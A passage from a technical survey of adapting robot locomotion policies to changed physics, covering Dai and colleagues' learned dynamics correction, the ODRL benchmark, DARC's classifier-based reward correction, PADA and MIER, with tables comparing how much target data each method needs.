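Here p̄ is the average dynamics of the simulator, p_t is the target dynamics, and f and f′ are the network before and after adjustment. The first part measures how well the network learned the simulator. The second is small if the adjustment matches the difference between the simulator and the target. The network therefore only needs to learn that difference from the real data, instead of learning to predict walking from scratch.

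PPO may find actions that earn high rewards only because the network predicts their effects incorrectly. To reduce this risk, Dai and colleagues train the network to predict several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, as happens when the policy trains inside it. They also give the network several output heads, trained on different samples of the data. Where the heads' predictions differ, the prediction is uncertain, and training discourages the policy from exploiting that prediction.

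Dai and colleagues collected data with the final simulator policy, several versions from late in its training, and copies with moderate noise added to their actions. This mix is a practical compromise between coverage and safety. Recordings of a single policy cover too few situations, so the network would have to extrapolate to predict what happens after any other action. Fully random actions would cover more, but the robot would fall. PPO changes a policy only gradually, so the recordings need to cover only behaviour close to the original policy.

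The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards. Most of the reward for walking depends on forward speed, which the robot does not measure, so retraining presumably relies on the branch that phase 3 left unchanged. That could be a problem on an oiled floor, where a slipping foot changes the relation between joint movement and body speed.

Dai and colleagues describe the adapted robot as competitive with conventional methods under the heavy payload and on the oiled floor, but they do not claim a consistent advantage. They did test a large mass change on hardware, which the successful MAML studies from 2018 to 2020 did not.

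### Reusing source data

A simulator can supply far more experience than a robot can collect after its physics changes. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning aims to use experience from the simulator (the source) directly when training a policy for the changed physics (the target). *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu et al., 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this problem. The learner gets plenty of source data but little target data, and is evaluated only on its return in the target.

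For Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the benchmark has these changes:

| Property | Target settings | Tasks per body |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal | 4 |
| Friction | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal | 4 |
| Range of joint movement | three levels for each of two joint changes | 6 |
| Size of body parts | three levels for each of two size changes | 6 |

There are 80 locomotion tasks, 18 maze tasks and 24 tasks for a robot hand. The source and target can each be a simulator that the learner may run or a fixed dataset, so researchers can test four combinations.

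The extreme gravity settings go far beyond those in earlier sections. At five times normal gravity, the old strides would need five times the torque, so the body may have to crawl. At a tenth of normal gravity, a jump with the same take-off speed lasts ten times as long. The source gait is therefore a poor guide to good behaviour in the target setting, which is a problem for any method that copies it.

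Lyu and colleagues score each policy as

100 × (J_method − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random),

where J_random is the return of a random policy and J_expert that of an expert policy. This adjusts for targets in which even an expert runs slowly. But unlike the recovered share, it doesn't subtract what the source policy could already achieve. The policy in the first section that recovered only 16% of the loss would score 53 here, taking the directly trained policy as the expert and a random policy's return as 0.

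### Deciding which source experience to trust

The methods in the benchmark differ mainly in how they treat source transitions that could not have happened in the target. Some keep only transitions with similar estimated values in both dynamics, and others give misleading transitions less weight. DARC lowers their rewards instead. An ideal correction would add

log p_t(s′ | s, a) − log p_s(s′ | s, a)

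to the source reward. It is negative when a transition is less likely in the target than in the source.

Neither probability has to be known. One classifier can learn to tell from s, a and s′ whether a transition came from the source or the target, and another can learn to do so from s and a alone. By Bayes' rule, the correction equals

log [ P(target | s, a, s′) / P(source | s, a, s′) ] − log [ P(target | s, a) / P(source | s, a) ].

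The second term removes differences that arise only because the two datasets contain different states and actions.

The single-joint example shows how quickly this penalty grows. Suppose the source body has normal mass, the torque is 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects each acceleration. The average penalty on the source data is:

| Target mass | 110% | 120% | 150% | 200% |
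|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per step | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 12.5 |

The penalty is proportional to the square of the torque. At double mass, a torque of 0.1 incurs an average penalty of only 0.125, so a policy trained on the corrected rewards may learn to avoid strong pushes, even though a heavy body needs stronger ones. Reweighting the source data cannot show how the heavy body responds to stronger pushes, so such methods should work best when the source and target dynamics overlap.

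Another approach uses models of the source and target dynamics to change the actions in source transitions. For example, if the target body has twice the mass of the source body, the source body's response to a torque of 1 becomes an example of the target body's response to a torque of 2. This makes much the same assumption as PADA, that the target can reproduce the source motion.

Lyu and colleagues found that no method in their benchmark performed best under every change in dynamics. A method that handles altered gravity well may therefore be a poor choice for a slippery floor or a damaged joint. Each task has only one source dynamics setting, so the benchmark does not test domain randomization or MAML in their usual form.

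### Rewards, target samples and safe data collection

The methods ask for very different things from the target. The times below assume HalfCheetah's 0.05 seconds per action.

| Method | Target data | Target rewards needed? | Policy that collects the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-difficulty sampling with domain randomization | none | no | none |
| PADA | 10,000 to 50,000 steps (8 to 42 minutes) | no | the adapting policy, with 1% random actions |
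| MIER | 400 steps (20 seconds) | yes | the meta-trained policy |
| Dai and colleagues | one set of real recordings | no | several working policies, some with added noise |
| ODRL with a fixed locomotion dataset | 5,000 steps (about 4 minutes) | yes, from the same reward function as the source | a random, partly trained or expert policy |

Among the methods that report how much target data they use, MIER uses the least, but it needs meta-training on many related tasks and a way to measure rewards. PADA needs neither, only a source policy and a model of the source dynamics. However, it collects at least 25 times as much target data as MIER and can only recover the old behaviour. MIER's approach is therefore more suitable for a robot that has lost the use of a joint and needs a new gait.

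Target data can also be harder to obtain than in a benchmark. ODRL includes datasets collected with partly trained policies that earn a third to a half of the expert's return. A developer whose robot has just become twice as heavy has no such policy, and random actions may produce only falls.

PADA's first actions can also be poor because its deviation model begins with random weights. On hardware, Dai and colleagues' approach is safer because it starts with policies that can already walk under the new conditions.

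A policy trained with domain randomization may keep the robot upright long enough to collect useful data for adaptation, even if it performs badly outside its training range. If the robot falls at once, a sensible alternative would be to add the payload in small steps and adapt after each one, though none of these studies tested this.
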